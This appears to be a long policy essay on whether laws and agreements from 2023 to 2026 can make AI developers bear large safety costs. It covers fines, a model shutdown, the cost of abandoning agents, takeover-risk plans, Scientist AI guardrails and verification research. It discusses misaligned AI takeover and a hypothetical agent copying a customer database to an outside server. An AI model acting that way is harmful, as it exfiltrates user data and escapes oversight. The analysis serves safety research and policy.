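A developer tempted to break a rule to avoid a delay will compare the fine with the sales it would lose by waiting. Suppose that obeying the rule would hold back a new Anthropic model for six weeks. Anthropic sells about $9.3 billion in that time, so if the model would have raised sales by 10 percent, the delay would cost $930 million. That is 930 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation but less than half of a 3 percent EU fine, which would be about $2.4 billion at the current sales rate. The delay would cost more than the EU fine only if the model would have raised sales by more than 26 percent, which is possible for a company whose sales grew by 45 percent in one quarter but would be a lot for a single model. SB 53's fine is therefore too small to deter a company from skipping a long delay, while the EU's might be large enough.

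### The June shutdown

The government action that cost a developer the most in this period was probably an export control order, not a safety law. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

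Anthropic kept growing quickly despite losing its best models for 19 days. Mowshowitz's growth figure implies that it sold about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $2.4 billion in an average 19 days. The shutdown must have cost it only a fraction of that $2.4 billion, because its older models were still available and it had released Fable 5 widely only in the week the shutdown began. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the next quarter, but blamed this mainly on its models and on problems with how Fable retains data.

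*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the shutdown should not count as a governed pause. A governed pause would stop a company from building its next model rather than make it withdraw its last one. It would begin before release and follow a rule the company had accepted in advance. Another difference matters for coordination. The order did not apply to Anthropic's rivals, so OpenAI and Google could go on selling their best models.

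Anthropic objected more to how the government had acted than to its power to block releases. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) quotes the company's view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. By contrast, the federal reviews that Trump had set up ten days earlier were voluntary and could take up to a month before a release.

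### What less autonomy would cost

A developer that chose a non-agentic design would give up much of what businesses now pay for. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that business customers provided more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter. Coding agents were one of the main reasons. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the yearly revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at $2.5 billion and growing, and its share of the business coding market at 54 percent.

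These figures don't show how much of either company's revenue depends on agents, so the cost of giving them up can only be estimated as a range. OpenAI would lose up to $5 billion a year if agents account for a tenth of its sales, and up to $20 billion if they account for 40 percent. The loss could be smaller, because some customers would accept a system that answers questions but doesn't do the work for them. But even $5 billion is more than three times the EU's maximum fine, and it would recur every year. In the two-developer example, the company that builds safely alone loses 4 of its 10 units of business. Giving up agents could plausibly cost a company that share of its business, far more than any other cost in the record.

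Anthropic has also committed to spending more per year than it currently earns. EconoTimes reports that the company's purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing capacity, total $900.9 billion, and that it expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. This averages about $108 billion a year, compared with current sales of $81 billion a year. A company with those obligations needs to keep growing and can't easily give up a major product, whatever its leaders think of the risk.

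A developer that stopped using agents in its own research would fall behind in research too, and Anthropic has told investors that it must not fall behind. In its prospectus, the company also warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

### Refused, or never asked

None of the main laws, bills or commitments from 2023 to 2026 called for developers to make the systems they sold less autonomous. The closest were the American and Chinese promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons and some military decisions, but those apply to armies and cost AI companies almost nothing. OpenAI accepted the 20 percent overhead of monitoring Astra so that it could keep selling agents. This made commercial sense, but it doesn't show what the company would have done if a law had required every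 developer to give up agents.

Labs and politicians rejected other proposals that would have placed large burdens on companies. No lab joined the six-month pause proposed in 2023. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned dangerous releases, and Cruz blocked the 45-day wait. But a veto shows what a governor will accept, and developers may be able to bear more than that. Anthropic and Musk both saw merit in SB 1047, although it would have covered their own models.

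Anthropic's promise to pause is harder to classify. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that the company dropped the one commitment that could have stopped a release. That is true, but a company that won't commit to pausing in advance may still pause when the time comes, and Anthropic did delay training nine months after dropping the commitment.

Keeping the promise had also become more expensive. Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise in 2023, according to Tech Trenches. By October 2026, its sales reached that amount in less than three weeks.

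The delays of 2026 show little about what a company would lose by choosing less autonomous designs, because a company can recover from a delay. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, so a developer that waits six weeks can hope to catch up with its next model. But it also found that businesses build coding agents deeply into their systems, which makes switching expensive. A developer that stopped selling agents while its rivals continued would lose those customers, and might not get them back even if it started selling agents again.

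## What does the record imply for research that depends on coordination?

Between 2023 and 2026, laws and agreements got rival developers to share small safety burdens, but none as large as giving up agents. People who followed these events closely still disagree about what safety researchers should work on. Some conclude that a technique's burden has to be small enough for a company to adopt it alone. Others think research that needs an agreement could prove useful, citing the new laws and developers' own requests for limits. A third group would prepare techniques for each level of effort governments and companies might make.

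### The case for cheap techniques

Christiano argued for reducing the safety tax years before any of these agreements existed. The original proposal for responsible scaling policies envisaged that companies would halt development when tests found dangerous capabilities. By early 2026, one of its co-authors had become pessimistic about companies' promises. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts by that co-author, argues that unilateral commitments of this kind are unlikely to hold, because many companies have written looser policies than Anthropic's and Anthropic has loosened its own.

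This admission carries some weight because it contradicts the writer's earlier hopes. But it concerns promises that each company made alone, and a law that bound every rival would remove the main reason to break them. The failure of voluntary frameworks is therefore much stronger evidence against unilateral promises than against regulation.

Companies also skip measures that seem fairly easy. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks about 40 known measures, none very hard, would probably deal with much of the risk from misaligned AI. But he has drastically lowered his estimate of "how many things AI companies have the time/appetite to do", according to *The current bottleneck is political will*. A company that can't find time for easy measures is unlikely to accept one that would lose it customers.

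Techniques that take few resources can also spread without a law. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises advice for a leading developer by Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, and Thomas Larsen. If the leader finds a way to align powerful AI that takes few resources, it can give the method away and its competitors will use it. If the method takes a lot of resources, competitors who are racing hard will refuse it even if it is given to them. The leader would then have to stay ahead of them, get governments to regulate them, or sabotage them.

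However, companies may not adopt a technique even if it costs little. *The current bottleneck is political will*, by the head of the think tank CeSIA, cites SaferAI's ratings of companies' safety practices. The best company scores 35 percent, while a company that adopted the best practices of all its rivals would score 59 percent. Companies could therefore improve a lot just by copying each other. More than a year after Anthropic published its work on classifiers, smaller developers still had no ready-made version to install, so each company's safety team had to build its own.

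A technique that works well enough and adds little expense or delay may not exist, either. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed, just as nobody can build a safe car without paying for seat belts. Alignment would take extra money, and extra computing can also make training take longer. If he is right, researchers who only consider competitive techniques have ruled out everything that would work for the most dangerous systems.

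### The case for relying on coordination

Developers that only made promises in 2023 now have duties that the EU and California can enforce with fines. These duties are light so far, but lawmakers can add heavier ones.

Some developers are asking for stricter regulation. In June 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for collective action on AI and said Anthropic would spend substantial money supporting its proposals for new laws. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes his call for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", including tests and audits like those for cars, aeroplanes and drugs. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says transparency "alone is no longer sufficient".

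In some cases, employees went further than their companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. It explains that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios reported that Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that people must coordinate to survive it. The chief executives endorsed a slowdown later, in September.

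A company can race and ask for a law requiring safety without being a hypocrite. In the two-developer example, each company would gain 4.5 units if a law made both build safely, but would lose 3.25 if it were the only one to do so. A company in that position should ask for the law and keep racing until the law is in place.

But a company that didn't want to slow down could make the same request, especially if it expected the government to refuse. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, and all three were well known when the executives spoke. Spending money to lobby for a specific bill is better evidence of sincerity than an endorsement, and voluntarily accepting a delay is stronger evidence than either.

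In an essay, the head of CeSIA gives a different reason for working on coordination. The essay argues that companies under competition don't adopt even known good practices, so governments will have to enforce them, and few people are trying to persuade governments to do so. The United States has roughly 3.6 AI governance researchers for every advocate, and the essay recommends at least one advocate per researcher and perhaps three. It also argues that politicians can change their minds, since 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023.

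The author makes a living from this kind of advocacy and tells readers to discount the argument for that reason. The author also values some technical research, including convincing demonstrations of risk and a shared library of safety techniques. The library would make safety cheaper for companies that adopt it voluntarily and would make it easier to pass a law requiring safety, so people who disagree about coordination could all support building the library.

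### Planning for different levels of effort

Greenblatt asks how hard governments and companies are trying, and then what research would help at that level of effort. He calls the levels Plans A to D, from most effort to least. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, used them in a scenario called *AI 2040*, with a fifth plan for a complete shutdown.

| Plan | What happens | Safety cost it allows |
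|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree to slow down and check each other's compliance | Years of delay, shared by rivals |
| B | The United States tries to hold back China's AI projects, including by sabotage | Whatever delay this buys |
| C | A responsible company spends its lead on safety | Part of a lead of one to 12 months |
| D | The race continues, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to add safeguards | Little more than those people can install |
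| S | Governments shut down advanced AI development | An open-ended halt |

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes the world as still mostly on Plan D. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A but does not predict that it will happen. Kokotajlo gave odds of 5 to 20 percent for Plan A or something like it. Greenblatt also thinks it is unlikely but worth pushing for, because even a partial or badly run version would help.

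According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, Greenblatt first estimated that the risk of AI takeover would fall from about 45 percent under Plan D to 7 percent under Plan A. He later raised the Plan A figure to about 19 percent. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent. These are personal judgements, and the change from 7 to 19 percent shows that the evidence constrains them only loosely.

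The estimates still help in comparing research projects. Suppose Plan A has a 10 percent chance and Plan D has a 90 percent chance. With Greenblatt's later figures, a project that raised the chance of Plan A to 11 percent would lower the total risk by 0.26 percentage points. A technique that needs few resources would achieve the same reduction if it lowered the risk under Plan D from 45 percent to about 44.7. So even if an agreement is unlikely, research that makes it slightly more likely can reduce risk as much as technical research on methods for use without one. The choice depends on which of the two changes a researcher could bring about.

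Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap shows how little safety a company can gain from its lead alone. Under Plan C, the leading company would by default develop its models until they could do most safety research themselves, then pause and use up most of its lead making them trustworthy. Even assuming the company is willing to make very large sacrifices, they consider a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome". They also discuss a company that stops improving its models and lets others overtake it so that it can devote everything to safety, but they think chief executives would almost certainly refuse to do this.

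Some useful steps fall between these plans. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One of his suggestions is to limit research and development to 20 percent of computing power and reserve the rest for serving customers. This would reduce companies' research without taking away the products they sell, so it might be easier to pass than a ban on agents.

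*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* also recommends preparing for several futures. It draws on a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that compares four scenarios and the conditions each needs to turn out well. Barnett and Scher prefer building the ability to halt AI development and then halting it, partly because this depends on the fewest conditions. But a plan with fewer conditions is not always more likely to succeed. A plan that needs five independent conditions, each 90 percent likely, has a 59 percent chance of meeting them all, which is better than a plan that needs only one condition that is 30 percent likely.

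### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is a non-agentic design that can be used with or without an agreement. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), where he and his colleagues proposed it, describes a system that would help researchers make discoveries and act as a guardrail on other companies' agents. It also presents the design as an alternative to building general-purpose agents.

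In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the system to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without behaving like one. The system would have no goals and no memory between questions. It would treat what people write as evidence about the world rather than as truth, and estimate how likely one statement is to be true given others.

As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm. Suppose the limit is one in 10,000 and an agent is about to copy a customer database to an outside server. If the guardrail puts the chance of serious harm at one in 50, it blocks the action. A stricter limit would prevent more harm but also stop more useful work.

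Developers would not need an agreement to adopt the guardrail if it were cheap and accurate enough, since OpenAI and Anthropic already pay for their own monitoring and classifiers. But a guardrail might have to be nearly as capable as the agent to judge every action the agent might take. LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, could pay to develop the guardrail, but a developer would still lose customers if the guardrail blocked too much legitimate work.

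For this use, the technical problems are probably a bigger obstacle than politics. *Have we already lost?* lists non-agentic AI scientists among several ambitious research programmes that had not produced major results by early 2026. In July 2026, LawZero published a mathematical argument for the safety of an honest predictor with no goals of its own, which it announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). This is progress on the theory, but developers will also want to know how well a working version performs and what it costs to run.

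Replacing agents with Scientist AI would require far more coordination, and no law or agreement in place by December 2026 protected a company from losing business if it made the switch. Bengio (2025) argues in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* for regulation as well as guardrails, but also suggests that non-agentic systems could be a step towards building safe agents. If safe agents performed as well as ordinary ones, developers would need an agreement only until the safe ones were ready.

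The record gives researchers a reason to work on the guardrail first, since the guardrail can help even if no agreement is ever reached. There is little in the record to suggest they should avoid Scientist AI itself.

### Proposals to limit AI to tools

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes preventing the development of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence and building other kinds of AI instead. In "Engineering the future," Aguirre argues that AI must remain a human tool for people to get its benefits without the risks. This would require institutions to enforce limits on computing power.

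Aguirre expects tool AI to remain an enormous industry even with these limits, because smaller models would still need huge amounts of computing. That makes the proposal less costly than a ban on AI, but a country that ignored the limits could sell agents to customers in other countries. Customers could also turn some tools into agents by writing a program that carries out the model's suggestions and prompts it for the next step. An effective rule would therefore have to cover how people use models as well as what developers sell.

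Aguirre also hopes that developers will be able to prove mathematically that a system has certain properties, for example that a human can shut it down. Researchers can already do this for short programs and simple properties, and AI that writes proofs could extend it to more complicated ones. Proofs could make a rule easier to enforce, but they wouldn't give a country a reason to accept it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an international halt, which its authors consider the only acceptable response to the danger of misaligned AI. They note that people could support a halt for other reasons, including mass unemployment, misuse and conflict between countries. These reasons could bring in more supporters, but they might want different exemptions. For example, someone who fears an AI takeover could accept a highly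 capable tool that can't act alone, while someone who fears losing a job could still be alarmed by it.

Almost none of the coordination these proposals need has happened. The United States and China are talking, but neither has accepted a limit on how capable its models may become. Research on tool AI can still produce useful products or a plan for a future crisis, but its main benefit depends on an agreement much larger than any that exists.

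### Research on verifying agreements

Verification means checking whether the other side is keeping an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that verification matters because states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how inspectors could find the computers used for AI, confirm that known computers aren't carrying out a large training run, and check that a developer's test results are authentic. The paper uses limits on computing power as a substitute for judging whether each AI system is safe, because researchers don't yet understand safety well enough to verify it directly.

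An inspector could repeat a sample of the work a data centre has declared and check whether the results match. If they don't, the operator might be hiding a training run. But AI models can give slightly different results on different machines, so the inspector must be able to tell normal variation from cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers this problem, along with ways to detect hidden flaws in chips and protect whistleblowers from their own governments.

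Plan A depends on tracking almost every advanced chip. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, because sales are recorded and large data centres are hard to hide. In a country with 10 million such chips, inspectors would miss about 150,000. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country with a hidden share of that size would need over a decade to reach runaway self-improvement and a decisive advantage. It could take less time if better algorithms greatly reduced the compute needed to train dangerous models.

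The equipment would be cheap. Kokotajlo estimates that it would cost a few billion dollars at first and add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre, or $50 million to $500 million for a $50 billion centre. That percentage is far below the 10 percent disadvantage that Christiano thought society could probably manage. Most of the burden of an agreement would come from the slower development that inspectors enforced.

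Sources disagree about how close the technology is to being ready. Astral Codex Ten expects it to take one or two years, and the head of CeSIA thinks basic methods are already good enough to begin. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the tools for pacing AI don't yet exist. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* notes that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core work, including physical inspection, as not started or not on track. Part of the disagreement arises because a limited agreement to inspect a few declared data centres could start with less than Plan A needs.

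Friedman's more serious objection is that inspections can't make a bad deal attractive. China might reject an agreement that preserved America's lead, and the United States might reject one that let China catch up. He also notes that the AI Futures Project gives its own agreement a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. He still supports verification research because he thinks countries should begin with small commitments and limited inspections.

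Verification research needs money and access to hardware before an agreement, but it doesn't require any company to give up a product. Its results could also help domestic regulators or the evaluators Amodei wants inside each company. Of the programmes discussed here, it is therefore the one most worth starting before governments are ready to cooperate. It would still be of limited use if nobody ever wanted to be inspected.

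### What such a short record can show

The events cover less than four years, while international agreements often take much longer. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but countries did not sign the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons until 1968. The blog Bayesian Investor argues that political opinion on AI is shifting so quickly that today's views are a poor guide to next year's.

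Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If that is right, an agreement reached after 22 years would come too late to be useful, and coordination would have to absorb large costs much sooner. The weak laws of 2026 are much less discouraging for someone who expects progress to take decades.

The record also contains fewer independent tests than it seems to. New York amended its law to match California's, EU experts built their Code largely on what companies already did, and OpenAI wrote one framework to satisfy several laws. The same few companies appear in almost every case. Much also depended on individual decisions, such as Newsom's veto and Trump's rejection of stronger rules, so a different governor or president could have changed several outcomes at once.

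The record also doesn't show whether coordination could secure the largest sacrifices, because no major bill called for developers to give up agents. Lawmakers may not have proposed this because they expected it to fail, or because few people had shown them a workable alternative. Building a better non-agentic system could make such a law possible if they lacked an alternative, but it may not change their minds if they expected the law to fail.

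Existing techniques also influenced the rules. SB 53 adds little burden because it requires safety frameworks that large developers had already published. This doesn't prove that lawmakers would reject a heavier burden if the safety benefit were clear.

A technique does not have to be cheap before a law requires it. In 1970 Congress ordered car makers to cut some emissions from new cars by 90 percent within about five years, although they had no proven way to do it. The full standards were later postponed, but most 1975 models had catalytic converters, devices that clean a car's exhaust. AI is a harder case, because the pollution from cars was visible and foreign rivals that ignored the rule could not easily replace the car makers.

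### An illustration with probabilities

This example uses invented numbers to show how someone might reason from the record. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that coordination will cover large safety costs in time.

The researcher then learns that safety law was still weak in 2026. Suppose the probability of this was 0.6 if coordination will eventually succeed, because strong laws take time, and 0.9 if it won't. The chance of success falls to

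(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.18 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 22 percent.

Next, the researcher learns that developers have asked for limits on themselves. If this had a probability of 0.5 in the successful case and 0.25 in the unsuccessful one, the chance rises to

(0.222 × 0.5) ÷ (0.222 × 0.5 + 0.778 × 0.25) ≈ 36 percent.

The two pieces of evidence together make the researcher slightly more optimistic than before. But other reasonable choices give quite different answers.

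| Probability of weak law if coordination succeeds / fails | Probability of requests if coordination succeeds / fails | Final chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.25 | 36 percent |
| 0.85 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.25 | 45 percent |
| 0.3 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.25 | 22 percent |
| 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.45 | 24 percent |
| 0.3 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.45 | 14 percent |

The 45 percent result assumes that nobody should have expected strong laws by 2026, so their absence is very weak evidence. The 14 percent result assumes that success would usually have produced stronger laws by then, and that companies ask for limits almost as often when they don't expect to get them as when they do.

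The calculation also treats the two facts as independent once the researcher has assumed that coordination will succeed or fail. They probably aren't, because weak laws are one reason companies ask for stronger ones. The second step should therefore use the probability that companies ask for stronger laws given that existing laws are weak.

Weak law may make companies more likely to request limits when coordination will fail, because they can ask for limits without expecting to face them. If this raises the probability of requests in that case from 0.25 to 0.5, requests are equally likely whether coordination will succeed or fail, and the estimated chance of success stays at 22 percent. If weak law instead mainly encourages companies that sincerely want limits to speak up, the probability of requests might rise from 0.5 to 0.75 when coordination will succeed and stay at 0.25 when it will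 fail. The estimated chance of success would then be 46 percent.

If coordination has a 36 percent chance of succeeding, a technique that helps only when it succeeds must then do about 2.8 times as much good as one that always helps to be an equally good choice for a researcher. At 14 percent, it must do about seven times as much. This comparison doesn't apply to verification research, which could raise the chance that coordination succeeds.
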